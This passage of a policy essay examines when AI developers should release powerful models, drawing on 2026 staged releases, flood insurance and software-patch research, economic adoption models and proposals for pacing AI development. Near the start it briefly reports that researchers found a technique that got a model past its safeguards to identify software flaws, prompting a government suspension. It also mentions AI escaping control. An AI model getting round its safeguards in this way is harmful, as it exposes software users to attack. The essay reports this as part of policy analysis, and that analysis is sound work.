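On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order gave no details of the security concern. It later restored access, and the launch announcement now carries a notice of the suspension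 and restoration.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed the order to a technique, found by researchers at Amazon, that made Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier that stopped the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

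The US government and the UK institute had helped test the safeguards for weeks before the launch. The US government objected only after the release, when an outside company reported a specific weakness, so even an institution with early access and expert staff acted after exposure. The order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence. The government restored access for a group of American organisations on 26 June, but others, including foreign partners, were still waiting at the end of the month. They could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover.

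### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol, and limited it to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the US government had asked for this. It added that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and others. About 20 government-approved companies took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials had been previewing the model for about a month.

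The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Before then, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Whether the government then gave permission is disputed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "green light", but a White House official replied that companies alone decide when to release and that an executive order of 2 June bars any compulsory licence. The order also asks companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

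Thirteen days is enough to test a product. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards blocked misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done, and a few weeks of feedback from 20 companies can help answer both questions. In that time, a company with its own security team could also scan some of its code and fix the worst problems.

A head start this short isn't enough for much else. Going by Anthropic's average patch time, which is probably optimistic, a serious open-source flaw found and reported on the first day would have been patched at about the time of the public release, and users would then have had to install the patch. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks or months and sometimes years. A school district or a court would have had little time even to arrange a meeting.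 Organisations outside the 20 also couldn't use the model and could only read about it.

OpenAI might reasonably answer that the real warning began in April, when Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do. Anyone responsible for software then had three months' notice that such models were coming, and could already scan code with the weaker models on sale. The 13 days look better as part of that longer warning, but the credit for it would go to Anthropic, a competitor.

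### Awareness and working capacity

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Nine months | Nine weeks before Fable 5, and longer for the abilities that Fable 5 blocks | 13 days |
| Who had access | Everyone to the smaller sizes; research partners to the larger ones | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | About 20 companies |
| What people prepared | Detectors, and cautious publication by other AI laboratories | Patches, fastest where companies owned the code | Mostly OpenAI's own safeguards |
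| What limited progress | Little awareness outside AI research, and a model too weak to alarm anyone | Too few people to check, report and fix flaws | Time |

The longest head start, OpenAI's, produced the least preparation outside the AI field. It gave the world nine months to get used to machine-written text, but no particular person had to act on the information. Mozilla's security team got a list of flaws in Firefox that its staff could fix. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software got similar lists but didn't have time to fix the flaws. The three cases differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of length, but a longer delay would have helped open-source software only if its maintainers had also had more help.

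The Glasswing result is also hard to apply to schools or courts. A software flaw is a specific mistake that a patch fixes for everyone who installs it. Machine-written homework has no equivalent patch, and a teacher who changes an assignment has to change it again the next year.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly because testers may soften their findings if the developer can cut them off. In 2026 Anthropic chose its own partners, in consultation with the US government, and the government approved OpenAI's. Both selections favoured large organisations that could use the model immediately. This is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly, but it leaves out most of the smaller organisations that take longest to install a patch.

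Developers can't guarantee the length of a head start either. By November 2019, students had published a model similar to GPT-2, and larger ones were available. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, somebody leaked the model after 12 days. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many rivals would match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months. OpenAI announced 24 days later that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing attacks.

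## Studies of preparation for disasters and software flaws

Economists have studied how people respond to floods and software flaws, which happen often enough for statistical analysis, unlike the head starts that AI developers have given. Floods make a good comparison because American homeowners have plenty of warning. Towns must display official flood maps, and most have decades of flood records.

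### Flood insurance after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so owners who want cover buy a separate policy each year through a federal programme. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) matched the number of these policies in each community with the floods that presidents declared disasters. Between 1990 and 2007, 92% of the counties in the sample had at least one such flood.

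Gallagher compared insurance purchases in each flooded community with those in the year before its flood, using other communities in the same state to account for general trends. This isolates the effect of a flood if its timing is random, which is plausible because purchases showed no trend in the years beforehand. Price can't explain a change in purchases, because the programme doesn't raise a home's premium after a flood.

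The number of flood insurance policies per person was 8% higher in the year of a flood and 9% higher a year later. The increase then shrank, and after nine years it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the peak, a town that had 100 policies would have had 109, so most uninsured owners remained uninsured. When the same place flooded again, the rise and decline repeated. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), which covers Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also reports a rise that quickly faded.

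The fading is hard to explain if people learn from the whole flood record. Suppose a town has flooded five times in 50 years and its residents estimate the yearly risk by dividing floods by years. If it floods again the next year, they would estimate 6/51, while residents of a similar town that escaped would estimate 5/51. The first estimate is a fifth higher, and it would still be a fifth higher after ten dry years in both towns, at 6/61 against 5/61. People who reasoned like this would keep their extra insurance. Gallagher's data fit better if people count a flood *k* years ago as only *δ*ᵏ of a flood, with *δ* below 1. If *δ* were 0.8, a nine-year-old flood would count for about 13% of a new one.

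Residents may be forgetting past floods, or they may be moving away and being replaced by newcomers who know only about the floods they have lived through. Models of both explanations fit the data, and Gallagher couldn't determine which is right. The second would also apply to the courts, where people who have never heard of *Mata* start representing themselves every year.

News of a flood also led people to buy flood insurance. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about 3%, a third of the increase in flooded communities. Distance from the flood mostly didn't matter once Gallagher accounted for the television market. Owners reacted just as strongly when the flooded county's history was unlike their own. This gives some support to the hope that a small harm in one place will teach people elsewhere, but people reacted much less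 to news of a flood than to one in their own community, and they didn't consider whether the news applied to them.

### What voters reward

Governments can prepare on behalf of people who won't, but elected officials need a reason to. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in some 3,000 American counties. It tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief, or on preparedness such as flood control, in the three years before an election.

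Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimated the return on preparedness by comparing disaster damage with preparedness spending in earlier years. A 1% increase in that spending, or about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage over a four-year election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million, or $7.37 for each extra dollar spent. Including damage prevented in later years, after allowing for interest and depreciation, raises the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

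The $7.37 estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13, though even the bottom of that range is above a dollar. The estimate is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, so the best project it turned down would probably have returned less.

Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but gave no more credit for collective relief, such as clearing debris, than for preparedness. This only partly supports the explanation that voters reward visible rescues and overlook less visible prevention. Delayed credit doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because voters ignored even preparedness projects that started and finished within a single presidential term. Large projects earned no more credit than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had heard of the projects.

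A school superintendent is in a similar position. Supervised exams benefit everybody a little, and no family receives a cheque.

### Disclosure and the speed of patches

A software vendor that receives a private report of a flaw knows exactly what is wrong and can usually fix it, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain any delay.

Researchers can study these delays partly because of the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. A graduate student released it in 1988, and it spread much faster than he had intended, halting a tenth of the internet within a day. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) recounts that the episode led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). CERT later began to pass reports of flaws to vendors and to publish them after a set period, with or without a patch.

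Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used CERT's records in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) to test whether publishing a flaw made vendors patch it faster. They found that publication raised the chance of a patch arriving at any given moment by a factor of nearly two and a half. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw was secret, the expected wait would be 100 days, and if publication raised that chance to 2.5%, the wait would be 40 days.

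The raw data seem to show the opposite. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted data from the research, found that publicly disclosed flaws had gone unpatched for longer than flaws known only to the vendor. This is probably because people who find a dangerous flaw have more reason to report it privately, and vendors hurry to fix dangerous flaws. The estimate by Arora and colleagues is more informative because it adjusts for severity, though no statistical adjustment is as good as choosing at random which flaws to publish.

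Other pressures also speed up patching. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors' patch times depended on how many other vendors shared the flaw, including vendors in different markets. One plausible reason is that the first vendor to release a patch reveals the flaw in the others' products. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues) found that vendors also patched faster under legislative pressure.

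Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other developers, set the best-known deadline. For more than a decade, its researchers had let vendors choose when a flaw became public. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team then gave every vendor 90 days, after which it would publish the details whether or not the flaw was fixed. By July 2025 it had applied this deadline to 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time.

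That total includes fixes that arrived during a 14-day extension, which the team offers if a patch is nearly ready. Since 2015, vendors had fixed 238 of 1,927 flaws in those two weeks, about one in eight, which suggests that many were working to the deadline. Google has no comparison group, however, and its researchers could have become better at writing reports over the same years. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

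### What a deadline adds to a warning

The vendors got the same technical information before and after Project Zero introduced its deadline. What changed was the cost of waiting.

A vendor pays for a patch, while its customers suffer most of the losses from an attack. Suppose that fixing a flaw in *T* days costs the vendor *A*/*T*, because hurrying is expensive, and that customers lose *B* for every day without a patch. The total cost, *A*/*T* + *BT*, is lowest at

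*T* = √(*A*/*B*)

If the vendor bears only a share *λ* of its customers' losses, it will instead minimise *A*/*T* + *λBT* and choose

*T* = √(*A*/(*λB*))

A vendor that bears a share *λ* of the losses will take 1/√*λ* times as long as it should to fix a flaw. If it bears a quarter of them, it will take twice as long, even if it knows everything about the danger. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) reaches the same general conclusion with a fuller model. In that model, a public body can correct the delay by giving the vendor less time before publishing the flaw. The vendor bears more of the losses after publication because it then faces attacks and angry customers.

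A deadline also helps other people know when to be ready. A fix to a chip's software does not protect phone users until phone makers include it in their own updates, and those companies may not know it is coming. Under a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, naming the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires. The notice leaves out technical details that would help an attacker (Willis, 2025).

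The GPT-3 paper's warning about essay fraud had none of these features. It gave schools no date, and no particular school would have suffered for ignoring it.

### The year 2000 date fault

The largest example of preparation before any harm also had a fixed deadline. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they would treat the year as 1900. Banks might miscalculate interest, and equipment that relied on dates might stop working.

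Programmers had warned about the Year 2000 bug since the 1970s, but organisations mostly ignored them while the date was far away. Companies and governments did most of the work in the second half of the 1990s, when they searched old code, corrected or replaced it, and tested the result. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more. American regulators made listed companies report on their progress.

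Very little went wrong because of the Y2K bug. An American system that processed spy satellite data failed for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Critics concluded that much of the money spent on preparation had been wasted. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had reportedly prepared far less and had few problems, as did many small businesses that had not prepared at all. It might have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

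Defenders of the spending replied that the places that spent little relied less on old custom-written software and benefited from corrections other people had paid for. A small business that installed a new version of its accounting package got the fix without knowing it. Testing had also found real faults that would have caused trouble.

Waiting was probably reasonable for a system whose failure would have meant a misdated invoice, but much less so for a bank's central ledger. Nobody can work out how much of the total was necessary, because no large bank left its systems alone for comparison. Preparation that works will often look unnecessary, and Healy and Malhotra suggest a similar problem for voters, who can't see the damage a flood defence prevented.

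### Explanations of late preparation

Political scientists have a well-developed account of why rules follow disasters. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood briefly come together. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied "focusing events", the sudden, harmful events that can create such a moment. For example, Congress had argued for years over who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

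The early work was useful in that case because Congress already had proposals when the spill made them urgent. Birkland also found that earthquakes tended to produce more lasting policy than hurricanes, partly because a community of scientists and engineers was ready to press for particular measures. A warning that prompts no action at first can therefore still affect the rules that follow a disaster. The FCC's earlier inquiry may have affected its ruling on the faked Biden call in the same way.

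Gallagher's flood study supports the idea that attention rises suddenly and then fades, although it covers households rather than legislatures. The work to fix the year 2000 software flaw counts against the idea that institutions need a disaster before they act. The theory is also easy to confirm by choosing only cases in which an event led to a law. A fair test would have to include the many disasters that changed nothing.

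Another explanation is that institutions receive many warnings and can't tell which are right. If one forecast in ten comes true, preparing for each one pays only when the loss it prevents is more than ten times the cost. The predictions of widespread election deepfakes show that doubt can be sensible. But uncertainty can't fully explain the delays. Homeowners with detailed flood maps still wait for a flood before preparing, and software vendors delay fixes for flaws they can confirm themselves.

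The vendor study is the best evidence that institutions also delay when they must pay for precautions that mostly benefit others. The same problem exists outside software. A publisher that checks every reference pays for the work, but the benefit goes mostly to scientists who would otherwise have been misled. By contrast, most organisations that corrected the dates in their computer systems before 2000 were protecting their own payrolls and accounts.

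People also find it hard to prepare for something they cannot try. Cai and Song (2016), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take up Decisions*, tested this with farmers in rural China who could buy a new kind of weather insurance. Farmers who first played a game with imaginary disasters and insurance payouts were 46% more likely to buy the insurance. Telling farmers the actual chance of a payout also increased purchases considerably, and when farmers got both treatments, the information had the larger effect.

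These findings are more encouraging for early warning than most of the evidence so far. Simulated experience can replace some real experience, and giving people a clear number can work at least as well. But the farmers had an easy decision, since they only had to buy a subsidised policy. Engineers had a similar advantage before 2000, because they could set the clock forward on a spare computer and see what failed.

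### How far the findings apply to AI

These studies measure simple actions, such as buying insurance or releasing a patch. Replacing homework essays takes far more work, so the delays are likely to be longer.

Gallagher's flood study also assumes that each community's risk was constant from 1958 to 2007. Under that assumption, owners were mistaken to forget old floods. AI changes every few months, so discounting old experience is partly correct. A curl developer who judged security reports in late 2026 by those of early 2025 would have dismissed many real ones. People may therefore learn less from an AI incident than from a flood, because the model involved will soon be out of date.

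Changing hazards also reduce the return on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated a return of $15 per dollar by assuming that a flood defence loses about 6% of its value each year. If a safeguard lost a third of its value each year instead, the same formula would give about $1.50 per dollar, which leaves little margin for error. The software Springer built to catch SCIgen papers was this kind of safeguard. Checking whether references exist and having students write under supervision should stay useful much longer, because neither depends on how a particular model writes.

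Software flaws are the closest match to AI harms, and security teams no longer think the old disclosure deadlines are adequate. Silvanovich (2026, *Policy and Disclosure*) called Project Zero's timeline "clearly insufficient". Language models have made it quicker to find flaws and to work out an attack from a patch, so users may be in danger as soon as a fix appears. Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that its deadline will drop from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*) reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because somebody else is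 increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

The evidence that deadlines work comes from a time when vendors received far fewer reports. Silvanovich notes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The volunteers who received Project Glasswing's reports already had about 4,500 waiting for a patch. A deadline can lead a company to fix a flaw sooner or hire more engineers, but it can do little to help a volunteer who already spends every free evening fixing flaws.

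## When to release, in models and proposals

Postponing a release gives every institution the same extra time, but institutions use it very differently. Schools did almost nothing with 30 months of warning, while Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox. The best release date therefore depends on how much work people do while they wait.

### What a month of warning is worth

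Suppose an institution needs *A* months of work to adapt, measured at the pace it reaches once the harm has arrived. It gets *w* months of warning and works during them at a fraction *r* of that pace. By the time of exposure it has done *r* × *w* months' worth of work, so the number of months without protection is

*A* − *r*·*w*

If an institution needs 24 months to adapt and gets six months' warning, preparing during the warning at a tenth of its pace after exposure (*r* = 0.1) leaves it unprotected for 23.4 months, compared with 19.2 months at *r* = 0.8. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for a school or a court, though it must have been close to zero for most schools before ChatGPT.

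At *r* = 0.1, an extra month of warning shortens the unprotected period by three days. The institution would need 20 years of warning to be ready on the day of exposure, compared with two and a half years at *r* = 0.8. If an institution barely prepares before exposure, postponing the release mostly delays the unprotected period rather than shortening it.

Supporters of gradual release expect real use to raise *r*. Suppose it reaches 0.8 because 5% of the eventual users get the model during the six months and the institution sees what they do with it. If harm is proportional to use, the harm those users cause adds 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months of full exposure, for a total of 19.5 months. That is still almost four months less than with a written warning that most people ignored.

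Whether a trial is worthwhile doesn't depend on its length, *w*. A trial with a share *s* of users loses *s*·*w* and gains *w* times the increase in *r*, so it is worthwhile whenever it speeds up preparation by more than *s*. Here the speedup is 0.7 and *s* is 0.05. A release to everybody can at best break even, because preparation can't speed up by more than its full later pace.

The arithmetic also assumes that early work stays useful. If a third of it is out of date by the time of exposure, as happened to software that publishers built to catch SCIgen papers, the saving shrinks by a third.

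This calculation fails for irreversible harm. Adding 0.3 months makes sense only if people can stop and repair the harm done during a trial. If one user in a million were willing and able to use a model to release a dangerous pathogen, a trial with 50,000 unvetted users would have about a 5% chance of including such a person, and no speed-up in preparation would make up for that.

### Learning before use and learning through use

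Economists have studied the same choice with more elaborate models, two of which lead to nearly opposite advice. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

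A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector switch when

gain from a year's use > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck

Here *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the worked example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is one half. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40, so more sectors can safely switch.

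In this example, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual output growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay sacrifices little when the future benefits are so large. By the same formula, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years in the 0.6-point case, partly because the two technologies start out equally good and an early switch gains almost nothing. People who began using ChatGPT in 2022, by contrast, presumably expected a larger gain.

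Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The wrong sectors may also adopt it first. Disinformation, for example, might be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxing use in each sector according to the damage that firms ignore. If that is impractical, regulators could create what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, letting low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt and barring the others until a set date.

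All of this rests on the assumption that learning takes time but doesn't require anyone to use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible use that the planner allows, so nobody learns anything if the planner allows no use.

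Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1, does damage of 4 if AI turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who can't learn should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. A planner who learns from use and can withdraw AI should accept up to about 39%. At 35%, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.4. The planner continues only if AI has proved safe, so the second period brings an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, which outweighs the loss.

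The advice changes if use is irreversible. At a 20% chance of harm, the planner should start with about 69% of possible use instead of all of it. At 26%, when a planner who couldn't learn would allow none, it is worth starting with about 47%. Caution and curiosity both lead to a partial release, although a much larger one than any vetted preview so far. (The formulas printed in the January 2024 draft contain slips, so these figures come from maximising its payoffs directly.)

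The record on machine-written text partly supports each assumption. Before any wide release, people knew that language models invent facts and could write essays, and Weiss found the weakness in the public comment system with one old laptop. But only real use showed that most American court filings with invented material would come from people without lawyers, or that the errors would shift from fake cases to false quotations. Gans similarly argues that laboratory studies can reveal the direct effects of AI in schools but not how students and teachers will adjust to each other.

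Both models assume that planners act as soon as they learn of the harm, but in practice acting was the slowest part. The first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on AI did so three and a half years after *Mata*. The case for learning through use depends on somebody being able to respond quickly. If Gans's planner at 35% learned of the harm but couldn't act on it during the second period, the expected result would fall from a gain of about 0.19 to a loss of 0.76.

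### Weak models as lessons

OpenAI's iterative deployment is close to Gans's reversible case, except that it relies on early models being weaker than later ones instead of limiting use to a small share of the public. Everybody meets a milder version of the problem. This works only if a weak model causes much less harm than a later one and institutions learn nearly as much from it.

It was plausible that releasing weaker models first would help institutions adapt to AI hacking, because those models found few serious flaws and software maintainers could watch the tools improve with each release. This was much less plausible for homework, because a model that writes a passable essay does most of the damage to take-home essays at once, and a better model adds little. ChatGPT also spread so quickly that no school could treat it as a trial.

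Institutions learned unevenly from early exposure. It helped New York's schools drop a poor policy and seems to have prompted some of Deezer's work on its detector. But *Mata* didn't stop lawyers from citing invented cases, and journals didn't set up a reliable check on references.

OpenAI has moved some way from learning by release, at least for its strongest future models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued on 30 November 2026 for shared limits on how far AI may outrun people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman were worried about losing control of AI, which is a different problem from essays and court filings, but requiring proof in advance is still a form of lab learning.

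Such a scheme needs people who can measure AI abilities and judge the proof. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed an earlier governance proposal from OpenAI and found its measurement methods, thresholds and assessing bodies far less developed than its call for federal law to override state law. Policymakers would have to build much of what was missing.

### Preparing for abilities that will spread anyway

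Other proposals are based on the view that nobody can hold back an AI ability for long. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change what AI can do, or who can get it, from adaptation, which reduces the damage from abilities that are already spreading. They compare the two to cutting carbon emissions and preparing for a warmer climate. Staged release belongs to the first group, although its purpose is to leave time for adaptation.

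They give two reasons for not relying on restrictions. One is that the cost of training falls quickly. Training GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. The other reason is that restrictions block good uses. A filter on questions about viruses may stop a terrorist, but it also stops medical students.

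Toner refines the cost argument by distinguishing the most advanced models from any fixed level of ability. Governments can track the most advanced models because training them takes enormous computing clusters. They can't track a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, in the same way, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. A regime that tried to would have to watch more and more people and would catch fewer of them.

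Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer before such an ability becomes common. Developers can keep new models private for a while, or researchers can forecast the ability sooner, for example by testing how much a model helps people with no training in biology. OpenAI had already judged from its tests that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so Toner thinks that buffer has begun. Much of the work to do in the meantime, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, needs no AI.

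In the arithmetic above, both ways of lengthening the buffer raise *w*. The cases suggest that raising *w* does little unless *r* is also high. Schools had a long buffer and didn't use it. Project Glasswing, the closest example yet of Toner's plan for software, worked well for companies that could repair their own code but slowly for volunteers. Toner doesn't expect the buffer to work by itself, and she also asks for large, urgent projects. She is pessimistic about adaptation if AI advances very fast, or if the danger comes from AI systems that escape control rather than from the people who use them.

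In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to rearrange their work around a new tool. They argue that governments should put resilience first, using that time to build general capacities that limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a single leak would then expose a society that had built no other defences.

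Their account fits the record well for organisations but less well for individuals. Students and litigants could cause trouble as soon as they could open a web page, while schools and courts changed as slowly as committees usually do. A slow economic transformation is little reassurance if most of the harm comes from people acting alone.

Resilience doesn't depend on guessing the next model or its release date. A publisher that looks up every reference can catch invented ones from any chatbot. But someone has to pay for resilience in advance, and the American voters Healy and Malhotra studied gave no credit for preparedness. It may well be a better use of government money than arguing over release dates and still be passed over in the budget every year.

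### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed recent proposal about timing. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called for slower gains in what AI can do, so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

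Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, speed limits, and rules for pacing the most advanced models. The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days that would start when a company had trained a significantly stronger model. Until the wait ended, the company couldn't use that model to help build the next one. The limit would not apply to the model's public release. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster.

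Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. In a separate decision that affects the public directly, the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause will last until the software that blocks misuse improves, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

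Critics who want AI to slow down consider the wait far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add "an extra year or two". The 126-day figure comes from a single forecasting model of unprecedented events, but the reason for the small effect doesn't depend on the model's details.

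Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September essay to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day offer, his *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) changed the 50 to 85. If six more generations of Claude would complete the process, as he assumes, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

Other critics object to who is proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He also questioned whether the industry should police itself. After the November essay, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. According to Parekh, the law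 would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers that complaint.

The proposal affects schools and courts only indirectly, by lengthening the interval between model generations. Even if they got all 126 days as warning time, an institution working at *r* = 0.1 would do less than two weeks' worth of preparation.

Anthropic's own delay shows what an organisation with a high *r* can do. Amodei said the delay had helped the company move people to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't show how serious the problems were. The company chose the delay, owned the systems and employed the engineers. No school district could have redirected its staff like that within six weeks.

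### What "timing" leaves unsaid

Debating whether to release a model in March or September obscures several other decisions, some of which matter more. The table lists those decisions alongside the quantities in the arithmetic.

| Decision | What it changes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The date | The length of the warning, *w* | GPT-2's nine months |
| How many people get access | The harm done during the warning | OpenAI's 20 partners for GPT-5.6 |
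| Who goes first | *r*, if the early users are the people who must do the work | Mozilla and Firefox |
| A deadline for defenders | *r*, because delay becomes costly | Google Project Zero's 90 days |
| Help for defenders | *r* or *A* | GitHub's checked reports for six projects |

Developers can tie a release to a date or to a condition. OpenAI's 13 days with GPT-5.6 worked like a date, whereas Anthropic's current pause depends on whether its safeguards improve. A condition protects the public better if somebody outside the company can check it. All the conditions so far concern the developer's own safeguards. No laboratory has said that it will wait until, for example, most courts can check citations automatically. That would be a strange promise, since one slow court system could delay a product for everybody.

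A small trial can also be spread too thinly. If 5% of a country's pupils tried a new model, each teacher might see one odd essay and ignore it. If the same number of pupils were concentrated in a few towns, schools there would have to deal with the problem, and other schools could copy their solution. But the pupils in those towns would bear all of the early harm.

Early access suits software flaws, because the company that owns the code can repair it. For other harms, the people who must adapt are often not the model's customers. A court clerk, for example, has no product to improve with a new model and may not want to use it, but could learn in an afternoon to recognize its false citations. None of OpenAI's outside partners for GPT-2 ran a school system or a court.

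Deadlines are the easiest of the five to introduce but, outside software, the least used. An education ministry could announce that in two years, marks for unsupervised essays will stop counting towards a qualification. It would not need any developer's cooperation to do this.

Help probably has the largest effect when the work is heavy. If we start again with 24 months of work, six months of warning and *r* = 0.1, doubling the warning saves another 0.6 months. A ready-made examination format that cut six months from the work would save the school all six. One body can design such a format for thousands of schools, just as GSA's single CAPTCHA could cover hundreds of agencies. The comparison favors help over delay in one respect, because somebody has to pay for the examinations, while delay costs the government nothing and its cost falls on developers and their customers.

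### Rivals and downloadable models

No developer can promise a warning longer than its lead over its rivals. If another company will release an equally capable model in three months, a developer that holds its own model back for a year gives institutions only three months of warning. At *r* = 0.8, they would do 2.4 months' worth of work instead of 9.6. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months.

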